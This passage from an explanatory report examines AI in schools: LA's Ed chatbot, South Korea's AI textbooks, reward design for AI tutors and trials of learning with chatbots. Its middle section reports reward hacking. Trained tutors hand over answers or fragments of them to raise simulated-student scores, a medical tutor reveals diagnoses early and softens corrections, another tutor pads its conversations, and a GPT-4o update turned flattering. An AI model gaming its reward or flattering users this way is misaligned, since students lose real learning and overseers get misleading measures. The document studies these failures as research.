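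The usual penalties also do little against a vendor that no longer exists. FERPA's requirement that a school shut out an offending vendor for at least five years has no effect, and a family that sued would have to wait with the other creditors. The district could still publish a list of the companies that received prompts, with a deletion certificate from each. There is no sign that it has, so families who used Ed cannot tell whether copies of their records survive.

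### South Korea's textbooks

South Korea's project started from teaching rather than records. In 2023, President Yoon Suk Yeol's government announced that publishers would produce digital textbooks with built-in AI and the same legal standing as printed ones. The first textbooks covered maths, English and computer science, and were meant for the third and fourth grades of elementary school and the first year of middle school and high school. More grades and subjects were to follow.

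A student signed in on a tablet or laptop and answered questions. The software used the answers to estimate the student's level, then offered easier explanations or harder problems. The English books could also give feedback on a student's spoken pronunciation. The software recorded answers and progress, and the teacher saw a summary on a dashboard and could assign different work to different children. The books combined functions that earlier projects had kept separate. They stored records, as ARIS did, but they also estimated a child's ability, as a risk score does, and used the estimate to adjust the work during the lesson.

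South Korea's education ministry approved the finished AI textbooks at the end of November 2024, and schools began using them in March 2025, after the winter holiday. One opposition lawmaker pointed out that publishers had 12 months to develop the books, compared with 18 for a printed textbook, and that the official review took three months instead of nine. No group of schools had used the approved books for a full term before the national launch.

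South Korea's AI textbooks cost far more than Ed. Press estimates put public spending at about 1.2 trillion won, or roughly $850 million, and publishers' investment at about 800 billion won more. The public figure overstates what the country lost because it includes spending that outlasts the textbooks, such as devices and teacher training.

Teachers and students soon complained of factual errors, technical faults that held up lessons, and extra work. Some of the extra work was predictable, because a teacher with 25 tablets has to get everyone signed in, deal with the tablets that fail and watch a dashboard while teaching, none of which a printed book requires. Any new system causes some of these problems in its first term, and complaints in the press don't show how common the errors were.

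### Bad product or new government?

The share of schools using the books fell from 37% to 19% within the year. Politics was involved from the beginning, so the drop may not simply reflect what teachers thought of the books.

The opposition had acted against the textbooks before any class used them. On 26 December 2024, weeks after Yoon's failed attempt to impose martial law, parliament passed a bill that reclassified them as "educational material". The acting president vetoed it in January, and the ministry compromised by letting each school decide whether to use them for the first year. Yoon was removed from office in April. Lee Jae-myung, whose party had passed the bill, won the presidential election in June, and on 4 August 2025 parliament passed the change again, this time without a veto.

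The new label mattered because the state pays for textbooks and schools have to choose one, whereas educational material is optional and schools generally buy it from their own budgets. The second adoption figure, 19%, comes from the term after the law changed. Schools that stopped using the books that autumn may have disliked them or been unable to afford them, and we can't tell which from the drop alone.

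The first figure is more revealing because in the spring the books were official textbooks that the national government was promoting, and nearly two-thirds of schools still declined them. But the schools were not judging the product alone. Almost every school in the conservative city of Daegu signed up, compared with fewer than one in ten in Sejong, the administrative capital. Classrooms in the two cities do not differ nearly that much, but the local education offices had different attitudes to the books, and Daegu's office pushed them hard.

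The change of government therefore best explains when the textbooks lost their status, and probably why they lost it so completely. The product's faults explain why few schools protested. Neither shows whether children learned more or less with the books. Like New York with ARIS, the ministry had not set up a comparison that could have answered that question. Without that evidence, it was easy for Yoon's party to launch the project and for Lee's to drop it.

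### South Korea in 2026

Schools can still use the books as optional material. In late November 2026, the Electronic Times article *AI교육 외치는 정부, 에듀테크는 푸대접* (박, 2026) reported that several publishers, including Chunjae Education, MiraeN and YBM, had cut developers and other staff and were struggling to recover their investment. Visang Education spent 37.3% less on research in the first three quarters of 2026 than a year earlier, and i-Scream Media 66% less, although both increased their sales and profits.

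The newspaper covers the technology industry and mostly reports the industry's view. Some fall in research spending was to be expected once the companies had finished building the textbooks. But the layoffs also matter to schools, because someone has to correct errors in a product that schools are still using. The government has offered the sector no new support programme, and its last educational technology plan dates from September 2023.

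South Korea's government also seems reluctant to pay for evidence. The education ministry, whose agencies mostly run projects of one to three years, had planned a national centre to study AI's long-term effects on education. The government left the centre's 3 billion won out of the 2027 budget it sent to parliament, according to 박 (2026), in *AI 시대 교육 '백년지대계' 연구 예산 전액 삭감*. That is about a quarter of one per cent of the estimated public spending on the textbooks. Researchers and companies have asked for the funding to be restored, and parliament could still do so.

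### Four checks and where they were missing

A solvency check would have mattered most in Los Angeles, where the district said that AllHere's financial trouble surprised it. Before signing, the district could have asked for audited accounts and called the customers the company listed. Afterwards, it could have required AllHere to report whenever its cash fell below, say, six months of costs. These steps might not have worked, because if the prosecutors are right, AllHere's founder also misled professional investors, who presumably asked similar questions. But a reference call is hard to fake, and a start-up with 50 employees and a product it had never built before was an obvious risk. In South Korea, the publishers were mostly established firms, and the state, their customer, withdrew.

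The clearest failure alleged against Ed concerns **data minimisation**, which the district's policies already required in substance. Nobody seems to have checked whether the software complied. A tester would have found the problem in an afternoon by signing in with an invented family, typing "Hello" and reading the resulting prompt. The Korean textbooks are a harder case, because adaptive software needs a record of the child's earlier answers. But it does not need a sister's attendance record, and a maths textbook has little use for recordings of spoken English.

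Neither Los Angeles nor South Korea ran a staged trial. Los Angeles planned to start with 100 schools, but a phased launch is a trial only if somebody decides beforehand which results would stop the next phase. Before any school had reported back, Carvalho told the public that Ed would succeed, which would have made stopping embarrassing. South Korea went straight from approval to a national launch, limited only by the compromise that let schools opt out. inBloom had also asked states to commit before it could show a benefit. Natalie Milman, a professor of educational technology at George Washington University, told Peetz Stephens and colleagues that districts should test any tool with a small group of its users and then invite public comment.

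**An exit plan** covers what happens when a project ends early. Los Angeles had only part of one. It owned the chatbot and kept the portal, but ownership was of little use without people who could supervise the software, and the district had relied on AllHere's employees for that. It could have trained its own staff to take over and made the deletion of student data a condition of the final payment. In South Korea, parliament changed the rules between two terms of the same school year. Schools had a few weeks to rearrange their teaching, and publishers were left with products that had lost most of their market. A law that let schools already using the books finish the year on the old terms would have cost little by comparison. It would also have produced a second term of results from schools that still had their funding.

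## 2019 to 2026: How tutoring software is rewarded in training, and where the reward goes wrong

ARIS, Nevada's risk score and the Korean textbooks could all run without anyone measuring whether students learned more. Developers now train some AI tutors with reinforcement learning, which requires a numerical reward. The program tries different actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward. If the reward is a poor proxy for learning, training can make the tutor worse in ways the reward doesn't measure.

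In 1960 Ronald Howard, a pioneer of the mathematics behind this method, suggested that computers could choose the order of lessons for each student. Two years later his doctoral student Richard Smallwood tried this with learners. In 1972 the psychologist Richard Atkinson described a program that picked which German words a student should practise next. Its reward counted only words the student had learned permanently, as measured by a delayed test.

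A 2019 review found at least 41 controlled studies of such programs run by the end of 2018. In just over half of them, the trained program beat every alternative, but the alternatives were often weak. Of the 24 studies that found a benefit, 17 compared the program with a random order of lessons or with other programs that nobody had shown to work. The clearest successes came in learning vocabulary and similar lists, where psychologists already had good models of forgetting. In subjects such as fractions, where each topic builds on others, no program beat every alternative. One program was rewarded for shortening the time students spent on each problem, and that time did fall, but quicker exercises would earn the reward as easily as better teaching.

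The most natural reward is a gain in test scores. *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning* describes an earlier system by Bassen and colleagues whose reward was a student's score on a test after the course minus the score on a test before it. That is close to what a school wants, but it produces only one number per student per course. A reward that developers can calculate after every answer gives them far more data. In *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026), the reward is zero when the student fails an exercise and grows with the exercise's difficulty when the student succeeds. For example, on a scale where the easiest exercise has difficulty 0, the paper's formula gives a student of ability 2 a 73% chance of solving an exercise of difficulty 1, 50% at difficulty 2 and 27% at difficulty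 3. Multiplying chance by difficulty gives expected rewards of 0.73, 1.00 and 0.81, so the program picks the exercise of difficulty 2.

The paper presents this reward as a way to keep students at "their challenge frontier", not as a direct measure of learning gains. The proxy is sensible, but the program gets the same reward whether a student understands the hard exercises or solves them with a friend's help.

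### Why a helpful model gives the answer

A student who wants someone else to do an exercise can ask the chatbot that set it. Teachers can also be tempted to do the work for a student. In 2007, the researchers Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven used the term "assistance dilemma" for the problem of deciding how much help to give. Too little help leaves the student stuck, while too much means the tutor has done the work.

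*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) gives two reasons why language models tend to help too much. The text they are first trained on is full of questions followed directly by answers. Developers then tune the models with feedback on single replies, which favours whatever looks helpful at that moment. Suppose a student asks how to solve 3x + 5 = 20. One reply works through the steps to x = 5, and another asks what the student could do to both sides to get rid of the 5. Someone who sees only these two replies will probably prefer the complete solution, because the benefit of the question appears several turns later.

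In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) had language models tutor a simulated student in maths while a separate model judged whether they gave away the solution. The open model Qwen2.5 gave it away in 29% of dialogues in its version with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and in 61% in its 72-billion version. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, did so in 35%. The 72-billion version of Qwen2.5 also raised the student's success rate more than three times as much as the 7-billion version, no doubt partly because it told the student more.

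Some newer models give away solutions much less often. In tests by Macina and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave away the solution in 5% of dialogues, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open model not specially trained as a tutor, did so in 9%. But these rates depend heavily on how the test is set up. The same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that gave away 29% of solutions in the 2025 study gave away 93% in the 2026 study, which used a different judge and allowed longer dialogues. A vendor's claim that its tutor "rarely gives answers" therefore means little without details of how the tutor was tested.

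Developers can prompt a model to be a patient tutor, but no prompt covers every situation in a lesson. They can also train a model to imitate transcripts of good tutoring. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues did this, the model's own score fell by about 7 percentage points on one maths benchmark and 9 on another. Or developers can let the model practise on students and reward it for what the students can do afterwards.

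### Practising on a simulated student

Reinforcement learning needs thousands of lessons, including many bad ones, so researchers use simulated students. The system that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues built, which later papers call TutorRL, works like this:

1. The system picks one of 10,000 maths problems. The simulated student, a small model named Llama-3.1-8B, can solve each of them alone in between 1% and 60% of attempts.
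2. The tutor model and the student model discuss the problem for up to 16 turns. Training changes only the tutor.
3. The student tries the same problem again several times, with the whole conversation still in view. Its share of correct answers is the main part of the reward.
4. Judge models read the conversation and check whether the tutor gave away the answer and whether it behaved like a good teacher. If any check fails, the system subtracts a penalty.
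5. The system does this eight times for each problem, compares the rewards and adjusts the tutor so that what it said in the better-scoring dialogues becomes more likely.

At the re-test, the student can still read everything the tutor wrote, so the surest way for the tutor to raise its score is to write down the answer. Suppose one tutor states the solution and the student then succeeds every time, for a score of 1.0. Another tutor explains the method and the student succeeds half the time, for 0.5. Without a penalty for stating the solution, training favours the first tutor. A penalty of 0.25 still leaves that tutor ahead at 0.75, and the penalty must exceed 0.5 before the second tutor scores higher.

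The results matched this reasoning. The table shows the rise in the student's success rate and the share of dialogues in which the tutor gave away the solution, for the same 7-billion-parameter model under different penalties.

| Penalty | Rise in success rate (percentage points) | Solutions given away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
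| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Training without a penalty for giving away answers tripled the rate at which the tutor did so, while the student's results on the measure used for the reward were the best yet. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that the model earns a high reward in a way its designers did not want. Ana's practice score of nine out of ten came about in the same way.

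Raising the penalty did not always reduce the handover of answers. Settings of 1.0 and 1.25 led to more handover than 0.75. Models with a low penalty also gave the answer in fragments. For example, a tutor can ask "2+3=?" when only that sum remains, which is technically a question but gives away the rest of the solution.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledged that the real measure of learning is a delayed test of whether the student can apply the method elsewhere. They had not tried the tutor on real students, and they warned that it could learn to take shortcuts if the reward was badly specified.

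### Hiding the tutor's words

Macina and colleagues, two of whom had worked on TutorRL, changed the test in October 2026. Their system, Eduardo, tutors a student on one problem and then tests the student on a similar one (a near-transfer test). They made 8,671 such pairs by having Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite maths problems with new numbers or a new story, and kept a rewritten problem only if the model could solve it from scratch and reach the same answer.

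Before the lesson, the simulated student tries the new problem 16 times without help. After the lesson it tries 16 more times, with the conversation in view but every message from the tutor replaced by a placeholder such as "(hidden)". Only the student's own messages remain, rather as if a teacher had collected the handouts before an exam. The reward rests on the normalised gain:

gain = (post − pre) / (1 − pre)

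Here "pre" is the share of correct attempts before the lesson and "post" is the share after it. The formula measures how much of the possible improvement the student achieved. A student who goes from 0.25 to 0.70 improves by 0.45 out of a possible 0.75, a gain of 0.60. A stronger student who goes from 0.50 to 0.80 also gains 0.60. If the student does worse after the lesson, the reward is simply the drop.

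Suppose a tutor tells the first student the answer. On a test like TutorRL's, the student copies it and scores 1.0 every time. Under this formula the gain would be (1.0 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 1.0, higher than that of the tutor that taught. On Eduardo's test, the student can no longer see what the tutor said and the problem is new, so having been told the answer should help little.

The system also has two pass-or-fail gates. A judge model checks that everything the tutor stated was correct, including any confirmation of the student's work, and that the tutor neither gave the solution nor left the student only trivial work. A tutor that fails either gate gets a fixed penalty, however much the student gained. Wordy tutors also get a smaller reward. In TutorRL, the size of the penalty mattered so much because it had to outweigh a reward for giving the answer. The new test does not reward giving the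 answer, so the same gates worked unchanged for models with 4, 9, 14 and 27 billion parameters.

### Telling that costs nothing

Macina and colleagues checked whether the gates are still necessary once the test no longer rewards telling. They retrained the smallest model with one part of the design removed at a time.

| Version of the 4-billion-parameter tutor | Simulated gain | Solutions handed over |
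| --- | --- | --- |
| Full design | 0.25 | 31% |
| Without the two gates | 0.23 | 61% |
| Tested on the same problem, not a new one | 0.23 | 47% |
| Tutor's words left visible | 0.24 | 13% |

The last row is unreliable because 40% of that tutor's dialogues broke off early. The most important row is the one without the gates, where the tutor handed over solutions about twice as often and the student's gain was practically the same. Handing over solutions no longer increased the reward, but it didn't reduce it either, so training didn't push the tutor to stop.

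The simulated student gains about 0.24 whether it works out the method or copies it into its own messages. Education research has found that a child who copies a worked solution usually learns less than one who produces it, which is why Macina and colleagues hid the tutor's words. Simulated gain therefore doesn't seem to capture the difference between Ana and Ben. In the same tests, models that gave away the solution in 83% to 93% of dialogues still produced gains of 0.13 to 0.14, while every competent tutor scored between 0.19 and 0.29. Macina and colleagues consider simulated gain too weak a measure for ranking tutors, and schools should treat it the same way when it appears in a sales brochure.

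This experiment used one model size and one training run per version, so small differences may be noise. But a difference of thirty percentage points is large, and the mechanism makes sense. The gates also have limits. The largest Eduardo model gave away solutions in 9% of dialogues, the same share as before training, and the smallest did so in nearly a third.

Training changed how the largest model taught in ways nobody had specified. Requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9% to 22% of its teaching moves, and guiding questions rose from 23% to 41%. Good tutors do both. These moves presumably earned reward because they make the student write down reasoning that remains after the tutor's words are removed.

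But the model stopped asking students to work independently. A good tutor gradually withdraws support, so that a student who needed five hints on Monday needs none by Friday. The benefit appears over many problems, while each of Eduardo's training dialogues covers a single problem and ends with a test, so letting the student struggle alone has an immediate downside and no later reward. Atkinson's 1972 reward did at least depend on what students remembered later. Students who used a tutor trained on single problems every day might answer its questions well but never learn to manage without them. That is an inference, since nobody has followed students over months with this model.

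### A medical tutor that spoiled the diagnosis

Answer handover also occurs outside maths. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinTutor-R1*, trained a tutor to lead groups of medical students through a patient's case, using simulated students, a simulated patient and two reviewing models. In early experiments they rewarded the tutor when the group reached the correct diagnosis, and it learned to reveal the diagnosis early. The students got the right answer without having to weigh the evidence, the skill that ward rounds are supposed to teach.

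Another early reward favoured a friendly tone, and the tutor then sometimes softened or avoided corrections when a student made a dangerous medical inference. This is more serious than in a maths lesson, because a future doctor who isn't corrected may repeat the error with a patient.

He and colleagues replaced these rewards with separate scores for dialogue structure, analysis of the students and clinical safety. They also added a veto, which turns the whole reward into a large penalty if the tutor makes a serious factual, safety or structural error. When they removed the veto as a test, the tutor's score for teaching strategy on one set of cases fell only from 8.33 to 8.30 out of 10, but its score for professionalism and safety fell from 8.26 to 6.92. Anyone who checked only the teaching score would have missed the larger drop. He and colleagues give no figures for the two shortcuts, but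 developers have little reason to invent failures of their own system.

Adding more criteria creates other problems. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model to score whole tutoring conversations on eight qualities, including accuracy, emotional support and how well the tutor avoided giving answers. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 81.5 to 88.6 out of 100, but the conversations grew from about 7 rounds to about 17. Longer conversations probably give a tutor more chances to display each quality. A penalty for extra turns brought the length back to 7 rounds but somewhat lowered the guidance score.

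The judge is also a proxy. Across 300 pairs of dialogues, it agreed with experienced teachers on which dialogue was better 82% of the time, and 69% of the time when the two were close. Training pushes the tutor towards whatever the judge prefers, even when the judge is wrong. In blind comparisons, teachers preferred PEARL to the model it was built on, but preferred GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash to PEARL.

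### Can a language model play a student?

All these systems depend on the simulated student behaving enough like a real one. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this is difficult because a language model cannot "unknow" what it has learned. A model can play a 12-year-old who is confused about fractions, but its knowledge of fractions still shapes what it writes.

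*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) tested how such a model responds to correction. A child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one, for example, gets 63 for 82 − 25. An explanation of borrowing might help, but an explanation of some other mistake should not, and neither should just being told to try again. The study gave seven language models a wrong answer to defend and then one of these three kinds of feedback.

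Llama-3.1-8B, which plays the student in both TutorRL and Eduardo, switched to the right answer on arithmetic problems 73% of the time after the relevant explanation, 68% after an irrelevant one and 59% after only being told it was wrong. A much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, did so 96%, 94% and 93% of the time. The models were mostly solving the problem again from their own knowledge once they saw a correction. A tutor trained on such a student gets nearly the same reward for a wrong diagnosis of the student's mistake as for a right one.

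Macina and colleagues do not ask their student model to pretend, so its errors are real failures to solve the problem. This partly answers Do and colleagues' criticism of play-acting, but a small language model's mistakes may still not resemble a child's. Macina and colleagues concede that their student model has no human working memory or emotions, and that a tutor trained on one model may become good at teaching only that model.

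Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, had language models write the student's next message in online chats between trained tutors and middle-school students, then compared it with what the student had actually written. With a prompt adapted from TutorRL, GPT-4.1 produced the same kind of message as the student, such as an answer or a question, about half the time. When the real student made an error, the model made the same error about 2% of the time. Small models trained on the transcripts matched the kind of message two-thirds of the time and the error 5% to 8% of the time. No simulation could score 100%, because two real children in the same conversation would also write different things, but 2% is very low for a tool meant to train tutors to deal with children's errors.

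Longer conversations may add another distortion. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) warns that a model playing a student with strong ADHD symptoms may drift towards focused, obedient replies because its training favours them. The tutor would then appear to have improved the student's concentration. The paper also cites interviews in which teachers who had taught simulated students complained that the students all used sophisticated language and showed little emotion.

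Better student simulators are possible. Do and colleagues trained two small models to hold on to a misconception until someone addressed it, which helped a lot on arithmetic and less on a wider range of maths questions. Chang and colleagues built a simulated student with explicit records of what it knows, how persistent it is and how well it pays attention. Experts still told its replies from real ones 62% of the time, compared with 63% and 65% for two older simulators and 50% for guessing. In *StudentSim* (2026), human judges rated a chess tutor trained with a purpose-built student simulator more highly than one trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student. That is encouraging, but the judges rated the tutors' explanations, and nobody measured whether a person played better chess afterwards.

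Simulated students are still useful for finding faults. If a tutor gives a simulated student the answer after three requests, it will probably do the same for a teenager. But simulations are much weaker evidence that a tutor works, so testing that requires trials with real students.

### What companies try to raise

After release, companies watch other figures. The language-learning company Duolingo reports daily active users to investors as a main measure of success. In 2020, its researchers described a program that learns which reminder to send each user and is rewarded when the user completes a lesson soon afterwards. More practice usually helps people learn a language, so measuring use is reasonable up to a point, but the figures would look the same if the lessons taught nothing.

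In a 2014 study, researchers trained a program to choose activities in an educational game so that players would complete as many levels as possible. It beat a sequence that experts had designed, which shows that reinforcement learning can keep students playing, but not whether they learned more. In Chang and colleagues' study, a tutor's conversations grew by accident from 7 to 17 rounds. A company that counted minutes would have seen this as a success and had no reason to add a penalty.

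OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it does not judge ChatGPT by time spent or clicks, but that it does pay attention to whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, because that suggests they find it useful. For homework, this measure does not distinguish a student who returns every evening because the chatbot explains things well from one who returns because it does the work.

Users' ratings have a similar weakness. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become flattering and too ready to agree. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. This is much the same failure as the medical tutor's reluctance to correct people, at the scale of a consumer product. A student with an assignment due in an hour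 would probably give a thumbs up to the answer and a thumbs down to a guiding question, though this is an inference.

Emotional attachment is the hardest of these targets to document. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users protested that they had lost a companion, and the company restored the model for paying customers within days. Attachment affected a commercial decision, but this does not show that OpenAI trained for it, and ChatGPT is not a school product. The case therefore supports only a limited inference for schools. A tutor that remembers a child's worries and greets her warmly may keep her coming back for reasons unrelated to the lessons, and the company would see only that she came back. Some school contracts now rule out companion chatbots.

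The documented cases in schools are cruder. Edmodo presumably earned more from advertisements when children spent more time in its virtual classrooms. Customers can also encourage the wrong target. New York's education department, for example, answered criticism of ARIS by pointing to the platform's growing number of users.

Most vendors depend on renewals, and districts rarely make public how they decide whether to renew. Districts can easily see logins, teachers' opinions and practice scores, so vendors probably have the most reason to improve those. Even careful researchers rely on such measures. He and colleagues had 200 medical students use their tutor and rate it from 1 to 10 on teaching quality, ease of interaction and whether they would recommend it. The tutor averaged 8.6, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o3 model. The students took no test of what they had learned, and He and colleagues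 say longer trials are still needed to measure learning.

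## 2024 to 2026: What trials and usage records show about learning with AI tutors

The best-known trial to test students after taking the AI away, published by Bastani and colleagues in 2025, divided about 1,000 Turkish high school students into three groups for maths practice. One group had a chatbot built on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, that would answer any question. Another had a version of GPT-4 that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answers. The third practised without AI. All three groups then sat an exam with no help.

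Students with plain GPT-4 scored 48% higher than the group without AI during practice but 17% lower on the exam, according to a summary in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026). The pattern matches the invented example of Ana and Ben, though Ana lost more on the unaided test.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) calculate that the exam loss was 0.19 standard deviations, which would move the middle student in a group of 100 down seven or eight places. The group with hints scored only 0.01 standard deviations below the group without AI. Giving hints instead of answers therefore removed nearly all the harm, but students learned no more from the hints than from practising alone.

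The trial does not show that GPT-4 made anyone worse at maths than before. Trattner (2026) points out in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* that scoring below another group does not necessarily mean losing a skill. The Turkish students probably learned something from practice, but less than their classmates did. The exam took place in the same 90-minute session as the practice, so the trial cannot show whether the gap would have grown or closed by the end of the year.

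GPT-4 is now several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes in maths, which helps students who want an explanation but also those who want an answer to copy. A repeat of the trial with a current model could come out either way. Most of the later trials can't isolate the effect of a newer model, because they also changed the subject, the country or the design of the tutor.

### Fourteen experiments

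Contractor and Reyes gathered the randomised experiments on AI and learning that appeared between 2023 and 2026. They kept the fourteen that had at least 50 students, a group without AI and a test taken without AI. On average, AI raised unaided test scores by 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. That is a good result for education research, where the median effect across 747 trials of school programmes is 0.10.

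The average hides a wide spread, as six of the fourteen show:

| Trial | Students | What the AI group had | Effect on unaided test (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turkey, maths | 839 | GPT-4 that gave answers | −0.19 |
| | | GPT-4 that gave hints | −0.01 |
| Sierra Leone, maths | 1,423 | Google's Gemini in half of the weekly lessons for eight weeks | +0.26 |
| Nigeria, English | 759 | A chatbot in after-school classes | +0.24 |
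| Nottingham, Esperanto | 572 | ChatGPT | +0.04 |
| | | ChatGPT with written advice on how to learn from it | −0.12 |
| Berlin, economics | 334 | A tutor available throughout | +0.34 |
| | | A tutor available after ten minutes of reading | +0.13 |
| Munich, programming | 275 | ChatGPT | −0.01 |
| | | A tutor designed for the course | −0.07 |

The two Nottingham results, the two Munich results and the smaller Berlin result are too close to zero to distinguish from no effect.

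The average of 0.19 is probably somewhat too high. Every estimate of 0.40 or more came from an experiment with fewer than 200 students, and small experiments that find no effect are less likely to be published. The three largest trials are a better guide, and their results range from a loss of 0.19 to a gain of 0.26. The gain in Nigeria may also come partly from the extra hours of English, since the classes took place after school.

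Both large successes took place in scheduled sessions with adults present. Teachers guided the sessions in Nigeria, and in Sierra Leone the AI tutor was part of ordinary maths lessons. Neither trial shows how the same students would have done with the same software at home.

### Why restricting the tutor helped in Turkey and not in Berlin

The Berlin result appears to contradict the Turkish one. Fischer and colleagues had 334 university students study two excerpts from a microeconomics textbook, some of them with a GPT-4 tutor that drew on the same text. Students who could use the tutor throughout did best on the exam. Those who could use it only after ten minutes of reading without it did not clearly outperform those who had only the textbook.

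The Turkish trial restricted the content of the tutor's responses, while the Berlin trial restricted when students could ask it questions. Students in the restricted Berlin group also had less time with the tutor. The gap between 0.34 and 0.13 may be partly due to chance, because a result that isn't clearly above zero can still be compatible with a sizeable gain.

The tasks also differed. The Turkish students had problems to solve, and Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) note in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* that the chatbot already had the questions loaded, so getting an answer took almost no effort. The Berlin students had a text to understand, so a tutor could do much less of the work for them. They were also paid for correct exam answers, which gave them a reason to use the tutor to understand the text.

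Contractor and Reyes tested whether the kind of AI use matters. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half the students could use AI, mostly through a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o. They scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the others on a test without AI immediately afterwards. A week later they were still 0.21 standard deviations ahead, though that estimate is less certain.

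A research assistant then read the chat logs and sorted the students by what they had asked for. Most had asked for explanations. About one AI user in eleven had mainly used ChatGPT to write the essay, and their essays scored 1.5 standard deviations higher than those of students without AI. That advantage had disappeared a week later, when the students wrote a new essay without AI. This fits the theory, but the group had only about six students, and they had chosen to use AI that way.

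Experiments that steer students towards one kind of use are stronger evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six, and in four of them students learned more when steered towards explanation or their own effort. The steering ranged from giving hints instead of answers, as in Turkey, to requiring students to take notes. Of the other two, one found that a purpose-built tutor did no better than ChatGPT, and the other found that written advice reduced pasted questions without raising exam scores. The type of use therefore probably explains much of the disagreement between trials, but telling students to use AI well does not reliably get them to do so.

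The Middlebury students also estimated how much AI had helped them, or would have helped. Those who had worked without it thought it would have raised their scores on the later test by 25.5 percentage points, but the real gain was 3.9. This is a good reason not to choose a tutor based on students' ratings.

### When students can finish early

Students using AI at home, unlike those in a laboratory, can spend the time it saves on things other than learning. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a university course on mathematical proof in which 75 randomly chosen students got an AI helper several weeks before the other 78. Their homework marks rose by 2.56 points. On the midterm exam, which everyone took without AI, they averaged 69.95 and the others 71.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study is too small to rule out a modest gain or loss, but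 a lecturer who looked only at homework would have concluded that the helper worked.

The University of Maryland ran a larger test of its own AI assistant before offering it to all 40,000 students, according to Barshay (2026) in *Same researcher, opposite results*. Testing first was unusual in this history. In autumn 2025, researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses, which had 2,379 students. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues compared sections of the same course and found that final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had the assistant. Across all the courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 and less certain. Activity in the university's online learning system fell by 0.90 standard deviations, and the estimated loss in grades was greater for students whose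 parents had not been to college.

Final grades can include coursework, so they don't only measure what students can do unaided. Grades may have dropped partly because students took less part in activities that earned marks. With only 30 instructors, a few unusual classes could also shift the result. But any help the assistant gave students in conversation did not make up for the work they stopped doing elsewhere.

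### What happened on a commercial maths platform

Rismanchian and colleagues looked for the same effect among students who had not joined any experiment. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, the publisher of ALEKS, a maths platform with more than four million students a year. They used 3.2 million records of students learning on ALEKS between 2015 and 2025. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot and answer within seconds by copying the reply, with graph problems, which are much harder to give to a chatbot because the student has to read a plot and manipulate it on the screen.

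After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the time students spent on word problems began to fall relative to the time they spent on graph problems. By autumn 2025 the relative fall was 31% in high school, 27% in college and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change in fifth grade. Response times for the two kinds of problem did not diverge on supervised placement tests, where students could not use AI, so students were evidently not just getting quicker at word problems.

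The evidence about knowledge is thinner. It comes from 6,698 answers to randomly chosen questions on supervised placement tests. The odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% compared with graph problems, with a confidence interval of 2% to 44%. If 70% of students used to get a question right, a 25% fall in the odds would mean about 64% do now.

On unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, and Rismanchian and colleagues argue that hardly anything except AI could explain a rise there alongside a fall on supervised tests. The rise is good evidence that students use AI during tests at home, but weaker evidence of why supervised scores fell, because a chatbot raises scores on a home test whether or not the student's own skills have declined. If students' reading had weakened over the same years, for example, they would also have done worse on word problems than on graphs. The records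 do not show which students used AI, so nobody can check whether those students are the ones who forgot.

### The Chinese panel

Strömberg and colleagues distinguished users from non-users by the students' own reports. They followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China for up to 30 months. In June 2025 the local education bureau asked each student when they had first used generative AI, and teachers told them to check the registration dates in their apps. About 80% had started by then. The researchers compared how each user's marks changed after they started using AI with changes over the same months among students who never started.

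Six months after starting, users scored 18% higher on homework and spent 45 minutes on an assignment instead of 64, but their marks in monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. In the high-stakes entrance exams for college and high school, the losses reached 18% and 24% after about two years. Nearly all the losses were among the 81% of users who finished homework faster than even the quickest non-users. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users did about as well as them in exams.

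Strömberg and colleagues estimate that monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 standard deviations, or about 0.7 by the measure most studies use. Even the smaller figure would be more than twice the gain from a good human tutoring programme. A loss that large among four students in five should lower the county's standing within its province, so comparing the county's results with the rest of the province would be a useful independent check.

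The method assumes that, without AI, users' marks would have followed the same path as non-users' marks. But a teenager might install a chatbot in the same month that they get a phone or lose interest in school. A student who had only lost interest would also rush through homework, but wouldn't get better marks for it, so the copying is probably real. It is harder to say how much of the exam loss copying caused, because students who have lost interest are the most likely to copy. The study is therefore better evidence for the direction of the Turkish result than for any particular effect size.

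### A tutor with a person checking every message

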